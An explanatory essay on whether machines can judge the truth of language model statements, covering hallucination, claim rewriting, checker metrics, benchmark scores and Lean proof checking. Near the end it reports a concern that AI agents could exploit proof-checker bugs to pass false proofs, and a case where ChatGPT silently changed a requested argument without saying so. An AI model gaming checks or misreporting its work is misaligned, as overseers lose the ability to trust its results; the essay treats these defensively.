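# Judging individual language model statements automatically, and whether the remaining errors are acceptable

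## The two questions and the terms they need

Automatic verification of language model output is the attempt to determine by machine whether a language model's statement is true. A language model is a program that continues a given text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such programs. Many of their answers are correct, but the incorrect ones read much the same. This raises two questions: whether a machine can judge the truth of a single generated statement without a person, and whether a high rate of success, say nine correct answers in ten, makes the remaining errors acceptable. Answering one question does not answer the other. A model could be 99% accurate even if nobody could identify its wrong answers, and a perfect error detector could exist for a model that is usually wrong.

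### How a language model produces a statement

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product, with words standing in for tokens:

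p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.05. The model then writes "Sydney" in about one run in twenty, and the false sentence is as grammatical as the true one. Later tokens depend on the wrong one, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes how an early mistake can lead to further errors. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, but errors remain because the most probable continuation can be false.

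The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Models learn spelling almost perfectly because it follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't follow any. If the training text mentions the birthday once or never, the model can still give a high probability to a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining pushes models towards plausible falsehoods even when the training text contains no errors. Later stages of training reduce the problem without removing it, partly because most tests reward guessing. A random birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

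When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers, including an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange. Asking a model how sure it is may not help much in identifying such errors. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports no clear general difference between the confidence models assigned to their correct and incorrect answers.

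Some systems search the web before they answer and add the text they find to the prompt. The model then produces its answer by the same procedure, which has no step that checks the finished sentence against the world. The model's internal computations might still contain some information about whether the sentence is true.

### Where human judgement enters

One question in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, asks for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) grades "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure as not attempted. Human judgement can enter this process at three points.

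**Meaning.** The question must specify the unit, the type of coal and the decimal place, because otherwise several different numbers would be right. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write and revise the questions, and people reviewed the results. The agent turned "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a 2020 Privy Council case. It discarded a question about the output of the Bingham Canyon copper mine as ambiguous. Sentences in ordinary conversation are not edited this way and are often ambiguous.

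A claim's **label** is the verdict that testers treat as correct when they test an automatic system. In AA-Omniscience, the reference answers serve as labels. They come from human-written publications that the designers accepted as authoritative.

A person or a program must compare the answer with the reference to reach a **verdict**. Jackson and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, because its grades agreed with manual human grading better than those of the other models they tried. The grader follows conventions its designers chose, which are not quite consistent. Its instructions count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. They even accept 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres.

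The phrase "without human judgement" can mean that any one of these is absent. A vendor who describes a product as fully automatic usually means only that the verdict is automatic. AA-Omniscience needs no human verdict on each answer, but people are still responsible for the reference answers and the choice of grader. A system can ask a model the same question ten times and count the agreeing answers without any labels, but its developer needs labels to find out whether the count is related to truth. A system that also did without human judgement about meaning would have to work out on its own what a sentence asserts.

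### Claims, hallucination and faithfulness

A claim is one statement taken from a model's output and worded so that it can be true or false on its own. "It opened in 1932" becomes a claim when "it" is replaced with "the Sydney Harbour Bridge". A claim's truth conditions are what the world would have to be like for it to be true. In this example, the bridge would have to have opened in 1932. Real answers often run several vague claims together, which Kalai and colleagues identify as an obstacle to measuring hallucination at all. They avoid this problem in their mathematical analysis by assuming that every plausible text belongs to either a set of valid texts or a set of errors.

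A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or made up, such as a reference to a journal article that does not exist. OpenAI uses the word for plausible but false statements, while *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also includes unsupported or self-contradictory content. The paper reserves "confabulation" for arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next, as the three dissertation titles did.

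Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with a given text. Suppose a newspaper article says a company was founded in 1987, but the true year is 1978. A summary that gives the year as 1987 is faithful but false, and one that gives it as 1978 is true but unfaithful. A text supports a claim if the claim follows from it, so the article supports the false date. Much of the early research concerned faithfulness. For example, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that summarization models frequently added content unfaithful to the source document. AA-Omniscience tests factuality and gives the model only the question, with no document.

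### How to measure a checker

A checker is any automatic system that gives a claim a verdict or a score. For example, a checker might assess 100 claims, 90 true and 10 false, and flag 8 of the false ones and 9 of the true ones.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of false claims that the checker flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of true claims that it lets pass, here 81 of 90, or 90%.

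Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone, since a checker that flags every claim has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The chance that a flagged claim is false also depends on how common false claims are. In the example, only 8 of the 17 flagged claims are false, because false claims were rare.

Many checkers give a score instead of a yes or no, so their sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold the user sets. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the checker scores a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For example, a checker might score two false claims 0.5 and 0.9, and three true claims 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The false claim has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6,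 or about 0.83.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are correct. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which the forecast was 80%. Language models can be far from calibrated. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on a ten-choice exam. They answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

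A well-calibrated model may still be unable to identify its errors. If a model is right nine times in ten and says it is "90% sure" of every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six models on one narrow task, reports a similar case. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so it carried almost no information about individual answers. Three of the other models reported higher confidence when they were wrong.

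### Three measures of one model

Accuracy, the usual meaning of "success rate", is the share of outputs that are correct. Results on AA-Omniscience come with two further measures, and the three are easy to confuse. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, now uses version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and the organisation repaired ambiguous questions and removed those that had become too easy. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

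On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so about 12% of the answers are wrong. The remaining 9% are partial answers or refusals. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, which here is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

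| Measure | Calculation | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 79% | How often a question gets a right answer |
| Net score | 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions | 67 | How far right answers outnumber wrong ones |
| Hallucination rate | incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted) | about 57% | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |

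A reader who takes 57% for the share of false answers is wrong by a factor of nearly five. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* makes this mistake. It defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total. Under the correct definition, the model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions, which fits its reported net score of 13.

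Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) and Gemini 4 Argon (High), have the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis page, at 4%. When they don't answer correctly, they almost always decline or give a partial answer. The rate doesn't measure how often they answer correctly. A model with a 4% rate that answered 40% of the questions correctly would be wrong on 2.4% of them and would decline or only partly answer nearly 58%. Its net score would be about 38, far below that of Claude Fable 5.2, although the hypothetical model would make a fifth as many errors. The small model LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8%. A model that knows little can still have a low rate, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

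A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. The newer model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and the two models' net scores were level. The best net scores have nonetheless risen quickly. The best model in Jackson and colleagues' original test of November 2025 scored 4.8, and Artificial Analysis listed a best score of 44 on the same scale before the questions were revised.

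The net score reflects a judgement about how serious errors are. It subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. With a penalty of three points, the threshold would be 75%. Kalai and colleagues think no single penalty suits every use, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

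Accuracy, net score and hallucination rate are the same whichever answer a user is reading. On 3,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gave roughly 2,370 correct answers and 360 wrong ones. Excluding partial answers and refusals, about 13% of its answers were wrong (360 of roughly 2,730). That percentage is closer to what the user wants to know, but it is still an average over questions that the designers selected for difficulty.

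## What a generated sentence says, and whether a person must interpret it

Before checking an answer, a person or program must work out what the answer asserts. Suppose a chatbot tells a tourist, "It is around 324 metres tall." The sentence is grammatical and specific, but it leaves out several details needed to judge whether it is true.

### From a sentence to a claim

The tourist had asked about the Eiffel Tower, so "it" presumably means the Eiffel Tower. But Las Vegas has a half-size copy about 165 metres tall, and if the tourist is there, the answer may be wrong by a factor of two. The Paris tower's height also changed in March 2022, when a new antenna raised it from 324 metres to 330. "Tall" may or may not include antennas, and without them the tower is about 300 metres. "Around" doesn't specify how much error is acceptable, though few tourists would care about the 6 metres added in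 2022, which are less than 2% of the height.

Depending on the date, the sentence can become either of these claims:

- In January 2022, the Eiffel Tower in Paris, including its antennas, was 324 metres tall to the nearest metre. (True)
- In December 2026, the Eiffel Tower in Paris, including its antennas, is 324 metres tall to the nearest metre. (False)

Two checkers with the same correct measurements could still reach opposite verdicts on the chatbot's sentence. A fuller sentence doesn't always solve the problem. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gave a model examples of statements that a researcher could check without further context. One of them, "The Eiffel Tower in Paris measures around 324 meters in height," has no date or margin of error.

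People can settle the meaning of "tall" by agreeing whether to count antennas, but other words are harder to define. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the Irish bookmaker Paddy Power deleted an offensive tweet, and a spokesperson said it was a joke and no offence was meant. A summary of the news report stated that the company had apologised. Some readers would call the remark an apology and others an excuse, even if they agreed on its wording.

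### Rewriting claims to stand alone

Many checkers split a long answer into short claims and look for evidence on each. Splitting removes context, so the system has to put some of it back, a step called decontextualization. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, show why replacing pronouns is not enough. In their example, a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson falsely says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If a program only changes "she" to "Ann Jansson", the claim can pass, because a search may find that a Swedish race walker with the same name did win a medal there. The program has to write "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" instead.

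Too much detail causes a different error. If the program adds Jansson's date of birth and her club, a document must confirm those details too, and few documents will. Gunjal and Durrett set two criteria for a rewritten claim. Decontextuality requires the claim, read alone, to have the same truth conditions as the original had in context. Minimality requires the program to choose, from the rewrites that meet the first criterion, the one that the most documents fully support.

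Gunjal and Durrett automated the procedure with GPT-4 Turbo, so no person has to interpret the individual sentence. The model first identifies the subject of a claim and judges from its training whether several people or things share that name. It might propose adding a profession or year of birth to "Charles Osgood", but it adds nothing to "Julius Robert Oppenheimer". It then rewrites the claim using the original answer. The method assumes that each claim has only one ambiguous name, and it can miss a namesake the model didn't learn about.

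In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett measured how often added detail could change a verdict. They rewrote 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers using two existing prompts. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area". They then had a model write an article that confirmed the date without mentioning that the album was a compilation. The article supported the original claim but not the longer version.

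An automatic checker found such reversals in 13.4% of claims with the simpler prompt and 3.9% with a more restrictive one. Gunjal and Durrett examined these cases by hand and judged that 72.5% and 43.8% of them, respectively, contained unnecessary information. That leaves roughly 10% and 2% of all claims, or 6% on average. If each claim independently had a 6% chance of being affected, about 60% of answers containing 15 claims would have at least one affected claim. The articles were designed to provoke the error, so it may be rarer with real documents.

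*DecMetrics* (2025) nevertheless uses the simpler prompt in its own checking system. It also has a program assess whether each claim can be verified, because a model's answer may include hypothetical cases or illustrations that it would be unfair to count as errors. The number of claims also depends on the method of splitting text. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which one method split biographies into an average of 20.2 claims each and another into 32.9. A single false claim would be about 5% of the shorter list and 3% of the longer one.

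### How often the meaning is unclear

Seo and colleagues looked for unclear statements in examples from 14 benchmarks that developers use to compare checkers. The benchmarks cover subjects including news, medicine and law. Each example has a statement, a document and a label for whether the document supports the statement, so the benchmarks don't measure whether the statement is true.

As a first filter, the researchers gave a Llama 3.1 model each statement without its document and discarded any it did not class as verifiable, which removed about 42% of the examples. The rejected statements included "Employees have 52 days to accept" and "The band will be inducted anyway." Someone who had read the surrounding text would probably know which employees and which band. The instructions also told the model to reject a statement if in doubt. The 42% figure therefore applies to isolated sentences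 under a strict filter, and doesn't mean that 42% of what chatbots write has no clear meaning. The share also varied widely between benchmarks. In a further trial with 100 statements from each, the model rejected 6 from Reveal and 85 from RAGTruth.

The researchers also removed statements that closely copied their documents, about 3% of the examples, and balanced the labels. After they removed some duplicates, 1,749 examples remained. They looked for problems in these as follows:

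1. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. The researchers kept the 40% of examples where at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Another model, GPT-4o mini, assessed the explanations in three separate roles. One checked whether the explanation covered the whole statement, another whether the reasoning matched the verdict, and another whether each step was justified. Only 344 examples passed all three checks.
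3. Five of the paper's authors inspected those 344, with two people on each example. They recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. An example took about four minutes on average.

The annotators found that 159 of the 1,749 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous and another 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label. The remaining 68 were errors by the models. In the first round, the two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the examples they inspected, and some annotation mistakes were corrected in a second round. These examples had been selected because a model had made a plausible case against the label, so agreement on ordinary statements could be much higher.

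The ambiguous examples fell into these categories:

| Ambiguity | Share | What causes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is incomplete or indirect | The document gives a surname and the statement a full name |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has several reasonable readings | Paddy Power's "apology" |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader needs a fact that is not in the document | The document lists a phonetic symbol and the statement names the Spanish letter ñ |
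| Numerical | 10.1% | The required precision is unclear | The document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | | |

Removing the ambiguous examples and correcting the labels changed how the checkers ranked. Seo and colleagues scored nine systems by macro F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and mistaken verdicts and gives the two labels equal weight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. MiniCheck, a small model built for checking claims against documents, fell from second to fifth, although its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second and its score from 72.7 to 85.4, so a developer choosing between MiniCheck and o1 using the original labels would have picked MiniCheck.

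The correction may have favoured large general models. Annotators examined a label only if such a model had disagreed with it, so any label errors the models shared would have remained. The researchers excluded the four models used in the search from the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them. Seo and colleagues also warn against generalising the combined 16% of ambiguous and mislabelled examples to the original benchmarks, because they filtered the data and did not inspect every example.

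On the ambiguous examples, o1 scored only 9.4, while a much smaller Llama model scored 13.5. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks followed different conventions for doubtful cases. The selection also explains part of the result, because an example could enter this group only if at least one large model disagreed with its label. Agreement between models is more informative because it doesn't depend on the labels. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with each other on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones, so the verdict on nearly a third of the ambiguous statements depended on which of the two a user chose.

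### A rule that holds in only part of a country

A missing detail in an answer about public services can affect someone's decisions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) describes a test in which staff at the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In the first phase, they annotated repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, assessing factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Models answered many questions accurately, but several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied in all four nations.

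Such an answer could be false or merely incomplete. The Open Data Institute, or ODI, a British research organisation, reports a simpler case. The model Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, where it is not. That claim is false. Suppose instead that a model writes "You can claim the Sure Start Maternity Grant" to a woman who meets the other conditions but hasn't mentioned where she lives. The sentence has at least three readings:

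- Every parent in the UK who meets the other conditions can claim the grant. This is false because of Scotland.
- This particular woman can claim the grant. This is true if she lives in England and false if she lives in Scotland.
- The UK has a grant of this name that some parents can claim. This is true, but it leaves out the restriction she needs to know about.

The word "you" is most naturally read as meaning this particular woman, so a checker can't give a verdict without knowing where she lives. If she had asked about the rules for the whole UK, an answer with no exceptions would normally mean that the rule applied throughout the country, so the answer would be false. Full Fact's description covers both problems because it criticises the models for omitting necessary caveats and for presenting local rules as general ones.

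A checker that examines claims one by one can also miss an omission. According to ODI, Qwen3-32B advised a small charity to follow the standard deadline for Self Assessment, a British tax return, without asking about the charity's legal form. The legal form determines which return the charity must file and when. The answer could state the standard deadline correctly and still cause the charity to miss its actual deadline. To catch this, a checker must also assess whether the whole answer is adequate for the question.

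Full Fact also found outdated information presented as current. A sentence that states the current amount of a benefit becomes false on the day the amount changes. Other claims stay false while the evidence about them improves. Full Fact (2026) found in August that several chatbots repeated misinformation about fake online content both before and after the charity had written about it. A fake photograph was already fake before the article appeared, but a checker would have found that harder to establish.

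Full Fact's staff could read the answers individually because they had chosen only 22 questions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well models answer people's questions about government services, has about 22,000 items. The paper warns that misinformation in this area could do severe harm, probably without anyone noticing. If a person had to interpret every answer, checks on this scale would be slow and expensive, and checking every conversation would be impossible in practice.

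### The argument that only a person can interpret

One argument concludes that a machine cannot take over this work even in principle:

1. A string of characters is true or false only under an interpretation.
2. Interpreting a string requires a grasp of its meaning or of the speaker's intention.
3. Machines have no such grasp.

If all of this is correct, a person must interpret a sentence before a machine can check it.

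A string clearly needs an interpretation. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam in which ants leave a pattern in the sand that resembles the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have not made a statement. A logic student called Luke who texts the same words has made a false statement about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel found the proof. Luke's message means this whether or not anyone reads it, since English already provides an interpretation. The need for an interpretation therefore doesn't show that a person must supply one for each sentence.

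Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism to argue that a language model can be more like Luke than like the ants, even though it has only processed text and has never met Peano or tasted an apple. Externalism is the view that a word's reference depends largely on its history, not on what is in the speaker's head. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel better, but his word still refers to Peano because he learned it from a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to experts. The text used to train a model consists of words with such histories, so the model's lack of experience is not enough to show that its words fail to refer.

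Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that language models' words refer. For words to refer, the speaker may need to belong to a linguistic community, or at least implicitly intend to use words as that community does. They leave open whether language models meet this condition. They also mention Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's proposal that models are outside our linguistic communities but their words refer anyway, because the models are sensitive to whether their training data are intelligible.

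A checker can assess a sentence as an ordinary reader of English would understand it, without waiting for philosophers to settle what, if anything, the model meant by it. Even if a chatbot's output is as meaningless in itself as the pattern in the sand, a tourist who reads "The Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall" will still form a belief about the tower, and that belief can be true or false.

The premise that interpretation requires access to an intention is weaker for a chatbot's sentences, because there may be no intention behind them. If a friend says they are moving to George Town, a listener can ask whether they mean the city in Malaysia or the one in the Cayman Islands, and the friend knows the answer. If a chatbot mentions George Town, asking it which one produces more generated text, which may not explain the earlier sentence. A human interpreter therefore has to rely on the conversation,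 general knowledge and the conventions of English, and a program can use much of the same material.

Applying a convention does not always require a grasp of meaning either. The date 04/05/2026 could be 4 May or 5 April. Once an office decides that the day comes first, simple software can read every date on its forms correctly. Most conventions of ordinary language are far more complicated, and nobody has written them all down, so it is harder to build a program that applies them reliably. But researchers can test how well a program does so.

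Seo and colleagues' results show that a model can sometimes read a statement and a document more accurately than the people who labelled them. Of the 344 examples the researchers inspected, 185 had a clear answer, and the annotators sided with the model against the original label in 117 of these, or 63%. The comparison favoured the model, because the researchers had selected well-argued objections and the annotators read the model's reasoning before deciding.

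The premise that machines lack any grasp of meaning is the most disputed. One reason to accept it is that language models seem indifferent to truth. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* presents a thesis by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt distinguishes bullshitters, who misrepresent what they are up to, from liars, who misrepresent the facts or their own beliefs. A student bluffing through an exam, for example, may not care whether the answers are true as long as they sound informed. Hicks and colleagues think ChatGPT produces text with the same lack of concern for truth.

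Indifference to truth does not make a sentence false. Frankfurt observes that bullshit "need not be false", and the bluffing student may correctly write that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If the thesis is right, readers have less reason to trust a model's sentence before anyone has checked it, but no reason to think it lacks truth conditions, since a meaningless sentence could be neither correct nor mistaken. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replies that suitable guardrails can prevent language models from bullshitting, and that the tendency depends on how a particular model is made. Even if Fisher is wrong, whether a clear claim about the height of the Eiffel Tower is true still depends only on the tower's height.

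The argument therefore doesn't establish that a person must interpret every sentence. Its weakest point is the assumption that interpretation always requires an inner grasp of meaning. A program might only need to apply the relevant conventions correctly. If "grasp" just means the ability to apply those conventions, whether machines lack it is an empirical question, and current models have at least part of it.

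### Setting a standard and applying it

People still have to decide which conventions a checker should follow. Seo and colleagues gave models two sets of instructions. In the more lenient set, a document had to strongly imply a statement but did not have to support it explicitly. In the stricter set, which included nine worked examples, models had to reject a statement if any of its information was missing from the document. Under the lenient instructions, o1 accepted 84% of the statements whose ambiguity depended on outside knowledge. Under the stricter ones, it accepted 53% of the same statements, checked against the same documents.

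Even with the stricter written instructions, the models still disagreed about linguistically ambiguous statements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 32% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 79%. Giving those statements to a person would not necessarily resolve the disagreement, since the human annotators often disagreed too. An organisation that wants consistent verdicts has to make its standard more specific, for instance by defining what counts as an apology.

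One decision of this kind can cover thousands of sentences. Full Fact could decide to read any unqualified statement of a rule as applying to the whole UK. A program could then mark the statement false whenever the rule differed in Scotland. An organisation with another purpose might instead have the program report that the statement is true in England and false in Scotland. People would choose a policy based on what readers need, and a program could apply it without a new human judgement for each answer.

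Sometimes a checker lacks a fact, such as where the pregnant woman lives. It can ask her, and she can answer without having to judge the claim. Other sentences will be hard to interpret in ways that nobody foresaw. The program can label these ambiguous and refer them to a person, but it may also choose a wrong reading without detecting that others were possible. A program that translates an English sentence into a formal statement can make this mistake in the translation, even if the test that follows is purely mechanical.

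## Claims that a machine can test outright

Once a claim has a definite meaning, a machine can sometimes test it with a fixed procedure, such as a calculation or a search for an exact string of words. The verdict needs no judgement, and any two machines that follow the procedure correctly will agree. But each procedure establishes only something narrow, and people can easily assume that a pass proves more than it does.

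### Calculations, programs and records

A chatbot might write that a company with 1,200 employees cut 15% of its staff and now has 1,020. A calculator can confirm that 1,200 less 15% is 1,020, but this shows only that the result follows from the inputs. If the company actually started with 1,500 employees, the claim is false even though the arithmetic is right.

Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs tried. Suppose a model writes a program that calls a year a leap year if it is divisible by 4. The program gives the right answers for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but the wrong one for 1900. The test also depends on the expected answers, because a tester who believes that 1900 was a leap year will pass the faulty program.

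A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but it may be about a simplified model of the program. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses a language called Cedar to write rules about who may access what. According to the website of Lean, a programming language and proof checker, AWS proved security properties of a model of Cedar. It then tests whether the production code behaves like the model, so the evidence about the software that customers use still comes partly from tests.

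A program can also check a claim against a record, such as a company's founding date against an official register. A match shows that the register lists that date under that name, but the register could be wrong, or the entry could belong to another company with the same name.

### How a proof checker works

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, or category of object, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

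Suppose Lean has a proof f that every number divisible by 4 is even, and a proof a that 12 is divisible by 4. A user can write f(12, a) to prove that 12 is even. A small program called the kernel checks that the types fit. f takes a number and a proof that this number is divisible by 4, so the kernel accepts f(12, a). If a only proved that 12 was divisible by 3, the kernel would reject the proof, although 12 would still be even. A rejection therefore doesn't show that a statement is false.

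People usually produce these objects with tactics, which are programs that construct proofs, or with a language model, and rarely write them by hand. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass. For the same reason, a proof that the kernel accepts is as good as any other, even if it came from a language model that often makes mistakes.

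Every proof depends on axioms, statements accepted without proof. A user could add "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom, or skip a step with the command "sorry", and the Lean file could still compile. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore tells authors to list the axioms a proof uses, and permits only Lean's three standard ones. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares Lean's logic with set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. It shows that, for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean can prove exactly what set theory can prove with the added assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" (an extremely large kind of infinity).

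The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed one that allowed a malicious program to get any statement accepted, including a false one. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a concern that AI agents might exploit bugs in proof checkers instead of finding real proofs, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

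### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) are closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. The function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have a real part of 1/2.

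The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Most of the work was mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two tools confirmed that the proved theorem was identical to the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof used only the three standard axioms. con-leche checked the exported proof, which was about 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

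These checks establish that Mathlib's statement follows from the axioms. They don't establish that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, it reads:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, then Re(s) = 1/2.

A reader comparing this with the English version has to know that natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so −2(n + 1) covers −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there, and the condition s ≠ 1 keeps that value from affecting the result. The reader also has to confirm that Mathlib defines ζ correctly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project to write these definitions and the formal statement. Experts in Lean and number theory have vetted both, and thanks to the automatic checks,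 they did not have to read the 17 million lines to know that the theorem is true.

A small slip can change what a formal statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, although nobody can prove it. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can then pass.

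Other theorems need much more human reading. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem asserts. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated of these definitions.

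### When the formal and English versions differ

A paper and its Lean code may prove different things. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

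A written proof can be wrong even when Lean code proves the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true theorem about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and the code compiled. They also found that in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, one estimate in the paper was stronger than the corresponding estimate in the code. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the code does not verify every step in the paper.

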